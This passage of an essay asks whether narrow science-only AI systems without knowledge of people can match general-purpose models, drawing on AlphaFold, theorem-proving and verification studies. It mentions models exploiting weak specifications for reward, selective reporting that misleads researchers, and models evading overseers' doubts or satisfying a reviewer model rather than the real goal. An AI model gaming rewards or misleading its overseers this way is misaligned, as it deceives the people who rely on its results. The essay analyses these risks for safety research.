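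In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) report a more positive result from over a million papers. They count a paper as creative if it is novel and widely cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined old ideas in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new concepts, as measured by new phrases.

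The two findings are compatible, because individual papers can combine ideas in original ways while scientists as a group crowd into fewer subjects. AI papers also attract more citations in general, so some of what Ding and colleagues measure as creativity may be popularity.

The evidence on AlphaFold, one narrow system, is also mixed. Hill and Stein found that biologists wrote relatively more papers about proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. The change was concentrated in studies that cited AlphaFold 2 and in proteins whose structures it predicted with high confidence.

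Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently. For proteins it predicts confidently in full, the rate of new experimental structures rose by 41 percent. Almost all of the increase came from further work on proteins that laboratories had already solved. First structures did not become more common, and those that appeared tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. Structures with entirely new folds became rarer.

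The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A biologist can use a predicted structure to write about a neglected protein whose structure no one has measured. That would raise Hill and Stein's count of papers but not Mohnen and Gans's count of first structures. Sun and colleagues followed the whole field over time, while Mohnen and Gans compared proteins with each other. A field can stop drifting away from novel proteins even if AlphaFold gives laboratories more reason to work on familiar ones. The Innovation Growth Lab study of AlphaFold could not rule out that AI concentrates research on problems suited to AI.

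If Mohnen and Gans are right, today's predictors reduce the variety of the data that later predictors will learn from. A laboratory that measures a strange new protein fold pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit from improving future predictors. Someone has to notice this and fund the work anyway. DeBardeleben recommends that research facilities keep some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their program. AlphaFold cannot make that decision, although the decision depends more on knowledge of biology and budgets than on insight into anyone's mind.

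### Sciences about people

Hao and colleagues left economics and psychology out of their study, so their results provide little evidence about these fields. But these are the hardest sciences to pursue under the restriction on human models, because humans are their subject.

Jones describes the steps of an economics project that uses US government records. The researcher thinks of a question, gets approval from the Census Bureau, learns how the databases work, writes code for the statistics and checks the results. The statistical code doesn't require understanding people, but the records describe what people earned and did, so a system that learned from those records would not be narrow in knowledge.

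Explaining the results usually takes more than statistics. If a government announces a tax on sugary drinks, sales might jump in the month before the tax begins and collapse in the month after. A system that modeled only how sales normally follow prices could not explain the jump and might greatly overestimate how much the tax had cut consumption. An economist would guess that shoppers expected higher prices and stocked up. Designers could add a simple rule about stocking up, much as Arbital's behaviorist genie would use approved models of minds, but a person would have to think of each such rule in advance.

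Some standard methods in psychology require deception. Participants may change their behavior if they guess what an experiment is about, so psychologists sometimes invent a cover story. To write a good one, they have to predict what participants will notice and suspect. Giving participants a false belief because it serves the experiment is strategic deception, even when an ethics committee has approved it. A system that could design such experiments well would have most of the skills that the restriction on modeling other minds is meant to keep out.

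Only some medical research has to account for patients' minds. An antibiotic can be tested on bacteria in a dish, but whether a painkiller works depends partly on what patients expect, which is why trials compare it with a placebo and hide who gets which. A computer can assign the treatments at random without understanding why this works, because the people who invented the method already worked that out. Informed consent is harder to reduce to a procedure, because someone has to notice when a patient has misunderstood the risks. Hebenstreit and colleagues call ethics approval the most human-centered of their nine tasks. Even in their most advanced scenario, where AI prepares the documents and predicts the requirements, people give the final approval.

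### Alignment research

For supporters of STEM AI, who accept its restriction for the sake of safety, research on aligning AI with people may be the most important work it leaves to humans. Hubinger argued in 2020 that STEM AI could not do this research at all. Developers would trust such a system because it does not think about people, but working out how to align an AI with people requires thinking about them, so asking the system to help would remove the reason for trusting it.

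That is convincing for questions such as what people would want from a powerful AI or how one might fool its overseers. But AI safety also includes problems that can be stated without mentioning people, such as verifying software. A developer writes a specification, such as a rule that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and proves that the program obeys it for every possible input. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that this method already protects some operating-system kernels, cryptography and access-control software. Verified access-control software could also restrict what an AI agent can reach, whatever its goals.

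Formal verification has been too much work for most software, because the proof is often three to ten times as long as the program, but AI is changing that. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 423 specifications in Lean and asked for programs with proofs. The model solved 95 percent of them, with up to 50 calls for each. This shows that AI can do most of these tasks once it has the specification. Nothing in the tasks requires a model of anyone, but GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model, so the result doesn't show that a system ignorant of people could do as well.

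Writing the specification is the other part that takes a lot of work. In one mathematics project, expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key theorem in Lean. A weak specification can also make a proof worthless. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Tan ran into this problem when training models to write verified programs in Dafny, another verification language. The average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models were partly exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work, the success rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, a more meaningful gain. Tan's early results with a different system were weak on tasks from a real cryptography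 library.

Narrow systems and people could divide the work on theorems about learning in a similar way. A theorem prover could check the safety theorem for Scientist AI, or search for a tighter bound, while treating "dangerous" as a label for some set of possible systems. People would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm and then show that the bound is low for a real network.

The output of tools for inspecting networks also needs someone to interpret it. A sparse autoencoder can find features without any information about what they mean. To recognize that a feature represents an intention to mislead, a researcher has to know what misleading someone involves.

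Hubinger's claim is therefore too strong if it covers every task that makes AI safer, but it holds for the central problem of deciding what an AI should do for people. Even if narrow systems help with some safety work, Hubinger's larger worry remains, because the same systems would speed up other research. Suppose formal tasks make up 30 percent of alignment research and 60 percent of the work of making AI more capable. These shares are invented, and the real ones could be the other way around. If a narrow system made all those tasks instantaneous, alignment research would go 1.43 times as fast and capabilities work 2.5 times as fast, so safety researchers would fall further behind despite getting more done each year.

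## General-purpose models doing the same science

General-purpose models can do some of the work that narrow systems leave to people, and can now do much of the narrow systems' own work. If they do it as well or better, developers have little commercial reason to accept the limits of a narrow system. Years before the current models existed, two writers disagreed about where this would lead.

### Two forecasts

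In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing an engine. Some services would build new ones, and together they could eventually do nearly everything people want from advanced AI. No single system would need long-term goals of its own, and Drexler thought developers would have little reason to build one that had them, since it would add risk without doing anything the services couldn't.

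These services would each have a narrow use but broad knowledge. Drexler's superhuman translator, for example, would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry because people write about all of them. If training rewarded both quality and efficiency, the system would use its computing only for the translation. Drexler also wanted AI to predict what people approve of by learning from news, fiction and law, so that designers could use the predictions to guide other services. That same year, Kumar and Garrabrant considered such knowledge dangerous because it helps a system produce bad work that looks good.

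Drexler recognized a version of this problem. If training rewards an adviser for how things turn out, it favors advice that manipulates the client's decision. Drexler proposed having the adviser work out the best version of each option as if the client had already chosen it, so that steering the choice earns no reward. He acknowledged that competition might still favor systems whose messages are appealing rather than sound.

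The essayist Gwern predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. A tool gives people information to act on, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent takes the actions itself. If waiting for a person's approval takes up half of a trading program's reaction time, improving the program can at most halve that time, so a firm that removes the person gets ahead.

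Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to consult a database, whereas a tool has to use whatever its designers give it. An agent can also refrain from acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

Neither argument depends on a system having information about people. NanoProof chooses which branch of a proof to explore and A-Lab chooses its next recipe, so a system can have some of the advantages Gwern describes with almost no such information. Agency may also add less than Gwern expected, because today's language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action.

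### Provers with and without tools

Theorem proving is a good place to test this, because researchers can run the same model with and without the ability to act. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop around Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, without training it further. Claude writes a proof, Lean tries to compile it, and any error messages go into the next attempt. Claude also keeps short notes on what has failed and can search Lean's library and the web. Once a proof compiles without any of the known tricks for faking a proof, a language-model reviewer checks that it still proves the original theorem.

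On a sample of 100 PutnamBench problems, Claude and the other models in the study each solved about 5 percent with 20 separate attempts and no feedback. In the loop, with up to 50 rounds and more time to reason, Claude solved 54.7 percent of the whole benchmark. Error messages helped most, followed by the notes and then the search tools.

Yao saw a similar jump with verified software. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent of the 423 tasks when it had five tries and could not reason first. With reasoning, a continuing conversation and a tool for searching Lean's library, it solved 60.3 percent within 10 calls and 95 percent within 50. Yao changed several things at once, so acting does not account for the whole gain.

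Both results support Gwern's claim that the ability to act makes a model better at intellectual work. But these agents could also fairly be called bounded services in Drexler's sense, because they can do little except edit a proof, run Lean and look things up, and they stop when the proof compiles.

Requena and colleagues compared their loop with provers that had special training in Lean. Besides PutnamBench, they used FATE-H and FATE-X, which cover advanced algebra, and LeanCat, which covers category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

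| Prover | Type | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialized | 7.1% | 3.0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialized | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Specialized, with tools | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the loop | General-purpose, with tools | 54.7% | 66.0% | 24.0% | 59.0% |

Claude had one run at each problem, while DeepSeek's prover had 1,024 attempts on PutnamBench. Seed-Prover 1.5, which had both special training and tools, beat Claude wherever both have scores. It could use ten days of a processor's time on each problem, whereas Claude's runs cost $12.60 on average. Special training apparently still helped when these systems came out. PutnamBench can no longer show whether it helps, because by September 2026 several systems had perfect scores, including one that uses a general-purpose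 model.

The comparison is also weak evidence about provers with no knowledge of people, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2 began as a general-purpose model that developers then trained further on proofs. The closest evidence about a prover trained without general text is still NanoProof, which is far too small for a fair comparison.

### Which models solved the open problems

Benchmarks consist of problems that people have already solved, but in 2026 AI also solved famous open problems. In the best-documented cases, the AI was a general-purpose model.

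One of these problems dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. A square grid does surprisingly well. If neighboring points are one unit apart, each point far from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away: four straight along the rows and columns, and eight that are 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size and all those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Distances that can arise in more ways give more pairs, up to about

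n^(1 + C / log log n),

where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero. For decades, most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this is small, it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the ratio of pairs in the new arrangements to pairs in the grid grows without limit. The grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but had not thought to use for plane geometry.

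OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem in particular, or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The October results are less informative about what kind of model is needed. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Readers can't tell from a finished proof whether a general-purpose model found it, but this one contains a clue. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, complained that the proof mentioned many earlier works without explaining why they mattered. A model that writes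 this way has presumably read a good deal of mathematical literature, unlike AlphaGeometry's first language model, which learned only from computer-generated theorems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November clearly involved a general-purpose model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who found the proof "working with Claude". In July, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years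 away, and Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who began with an easier version of the problem and guided the search toward one that might allow two ideas to be combined, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers essential. How much people contributed to other results is disputed. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning what method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations about the proof's origins.

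Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

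Claude knows a lot about people, but that knowledge could not have helped it get a false proof past these checks unless it also helped find a bug that all the checkers share. For mathematics with a trusted formal statement, a strict verifier therefore gives people much of the protection they might seek by using a narrow system. The protection was weaker for the October results that had no Lean proof, because mathematicians had to judge them by reading.

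### Protein design

General-purpose models are not as far ahead in biology. In "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. Specialized models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

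Biohub's specialized model, ESMFold2, had higher success rates even on its hardest targets: 36 percent for small binding proteins and 15 percent for antibody-based designs. At an 11 percent success rate, a laboratory would need to make 20 designs for a 90 percent chance of at least one that binds:

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90.

At 36 percent it would need only six. But OpenAI and Biohub chose different targets, and some targets are much harder than others. A fair test would give the same targets to GPT-6.2 alone, the specialized models alone, and both together.

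Mathematics may suit language models better than biology does because mathematicians write their arguments down. A paper about a protein usually describes its shape in a few sentences, while the position of each atom is in a database. A model trained on every biology paper would still need to get those positions elsewhere, and a specialized predictor is a convenient source.

### A language model with a scorer

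Many research systems now combine general-purpose and narrow parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve pairs Gemini with an automatic scorer to improve computer programs:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a scorer that runs any new version and returns a number, such as its speed or error rate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Gemini suggests changes to the code.
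4. The scorer runs the changed program, and AlphaEvolve adds good ones to its collection.
5. The cycle starts again from step 2.

Gemini's suggestions can be mostly bad. Suppose one change in 200 makes a program 1 percent faster and the scorer rejects all the others. After 10,000 changes, about 50 improvements have accumulated, and the program runs

1.01^50 ≈ 1.64

times as fast. A language model without a scorer would have to recognize those 50 changes itself.

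In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Mathematicians also want to know how the work grows for larger grids. Multiplying two n-by-n grids takes roughly n^ω steps, and nobody knew the smallest possible ω. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. AlphaEvolve's scorer could not have established this, because it tests one program at a time and the theorem rules out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of.

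In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias describe a research tool, based partly on AlphaEvolve, that tests thousands of versions of a program in parallel for problems such as forecasting solar power or the spread of disease. Solar power depends mainly on the weather, but the spread of disease also depends on whether frightened people stay at home. A good disease forecast may therefore need at least a crude model of behavior, even if forecasts are scored only by comparing predicted cases with real ones.

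### Agents that use AlphaFold

A general-purpose agent can also use narrow systems as tools. Google's Science Skills, which Kohli and Matias announced in the same article, connects agents to more than 30 biology databases and tools, including the AlphaFold database. Google's researchers used it to study a rare disease caused by mutations in the AK2 gene. An agent working on such a question might look up the protein's normal sequence, fetch AlphaFold's predicted structure, find where each mutation falls and check whether related proteins have the same amino acid there. It would then explain how the mutations might cause the disease.

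AlphaFold does the same thing here as when a biologist looks up the structure. The agent, however, has to work out what the researcher wants to know, decide which results to mention and write something the researcher will understand. If it examined ten possible mechanisms and reported only the most striking, every structure in the report could be accurate and the researcher would still be misled. The combined system is therefore no safer than the general-purpose model that runs it, unless someone checks the conclusion independently.

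Models of other minds can also enter in less obvious places. In the proving loop that Requena and colleagues built, the reviewing agent's objections go back to the prover, which revises its proof until the reviewer accepts it. Lean has already checked the logic by then, but the reviewer is a language model, and its judgments go beyond that check. Nobody trained the prover to satisfy the reviewer, yet over 50 rounds the loop keeps whatever the reviewer accepts. AlphaEvolve has a weaker version of this. Its prompts contain earlier programs, so a comment in the code could influence Gemini's later suggestions without affecting the score.

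Some of this knowledge of people is useful. In August 2026, Claude found a related result while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. NanoProof could not suggest this because it does not model mathematicians or their wish to check its work. A model that can anticipate mathematicians' doubts may also be better at evading those doubts.

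### Where developers put their effort

In May 2026, Google executives Kohli and Matias wrote that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models" but from general agents that help researchers in every field. They were announcing a product, so the claim is partly advertising, and the same article praises AlphaFold, a specialized model.

That summer, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* describes where its members went. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Others moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, and a spokesperson said that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier. The AlphaFold database and prediction server remain available.

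John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, wasn't surprised that the company had moved on, because it had chosen a problem where it could tell whether it had succeeded, and it had. Its decision therefore need not count against narrow systems. Groups elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work. Moult also said that many related problems remain, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes. Once a narrow system has solved its problem, the company that built it has to decide whether the next problem justifies a team.

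Investors still put money into specialized science. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion to develop its drug-design system, IsoDDE, and to move its first medicines toward clinical trials. IsoDDE's core models simulate molecules, but the company combines them with agents that "navigate and reason over" biological systems. The investors are betting on AI drug design, and there is no sign in the investment that they care whether the AI knows about people.

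Drexler expected broadly capable systems to coordinate narrower ones, and these companies are building roughly that. But the coordinator is usually a general-purpose model that can act for long stretches, as Gwern predicted.

### Knowledge of people and knowledge from people

General-purpose models learn about science and about people from the same text, so their scientific success doesn't show which kind of knowledge helps. Understanding people might contribute directly, for example by helping a model infer what a mathematician meant by a vague remark in a paper, or why a field gave up on a promising method. But a model might also be able to prove the same theorems without this understanding.

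For formal proofs, the evidence leans toward the second explanation. In olympiad geometry, a model first trained on mathematical text did no better than one of the same size trained only on synthetic problems. Requena and colleagues found that Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models in the same loop, and much of the difference seems to come from knowledge of Lean. Faulty references to Lean's libraries, often to outdated versions, made up 56 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 1.1 and 0.4 percent for the two Claude models.

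A model that doesn't need text about people to do science could still benefit from text written by people. When mathematicians explain why they tried an approach, they show how to plan a proof, and Shah argued that it is much easier to learn reasoning from humans than from scratch. A model could in principle learn this from textbooks and papers without reading novels, arguments or advice columns.

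In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 106 billion tokens of scientific papers, textbooks, reference works and similar material. Ross Taylor and colleagues reported that it recalled equations better than GPT-3, scoring 68.2 percent against 49.0. It also beat two larger models on a broad collection of language tasks, although it had not been trained on general web text. Scientific papers include psychology, so Galactica's knowledge was not narrow. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days, when users showed that Galactica could produce authoritative-sounding nonsense despite its scientific training.

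Another approach is to remove one subject from otherwise general training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, though they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

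That is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a scientific model with little knowledge of people, but human psychology would be much harder to filter out than weapons biology, because nearly everything people write reflects it. A model can learn something about what readers believe even from a proof that begins "one might expect".

A more direct experiment would train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, one on general text and the other on mathematics, physical science and code, with conversations, stories and psychology filtered out. Both would then get the same practice in Lean and the same tools. Researchers could compare them on new theorems and on questions about what a misinformed person would believe. If the filtered model matched the other on theorems but failed the questions about beliefs, knowledge of people would look like a by-product of training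 on general text rather than something needed to prove theorems. Nobody seems to have done this at the scale of today's leading models, probably because training one is so expensive.

### Allowing narrow systems and restricting general ones

Some people want governments to make this choice for developers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to keep companies from building systems that combine all three, while encouraging tools that do not. AlphaFold would qualify as such a tool, since it is very good at its job but neither general nor autonomous. Max Tegmark, who supervised Yao's thesis on verified software, has also argued for building tools that people can control instead of racing to build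 general intelligence.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, drafted an international agreement in 2025. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, but the body in charge could exempt activities it judged safe, such as medical technology.

Limits on computing are easier to enforce than a definition of narrowness, but they don't separate narrow systems from general ones. GPT-3, a general language model, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, which is under MIRI's limit. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took 1.07 × 10^24, just over the limit. A company could therefore train another GPT-3 but would need an exception to train ESM3, even though ESM3's training data consist of proteins.

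Competition is also a problem for any such rule. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to act more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies want agents because their customers do. A country that allowed only narrow systems would fall behind one that did not. This objection is stronger now than when Drexler and Gwern were writing, because the benefits such a country would give up were mostly hypothetical in 2019 and by 2026 include a machine that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

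Drexler thought competition would push people to hand fast tactical decisions to machines, but not strategic ones, where there is time to weigh a machine's advice. Scientific research often allows that time too, particularly when experiments are slow. This explains why people might stay in charge of general-purpose models, but not why they would do without them. Competitors would give them up only if they all agreed to the same limits and could check each other's compliance, which is why MIRI's researchers wrote a treaty and not a code of conduct.

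The treaty's inspectors would soon have to distinguish narrow use from narrow knowledge. A company could train a general-purpose model on proofs, sell it only as a theorem prover and ask for an exception. If exceptions depended only on the task, the model would qualify despite everything it had learned about people. Inspectors would also have to examine the training data, and the company would have to keep a tamper-proof record of it.
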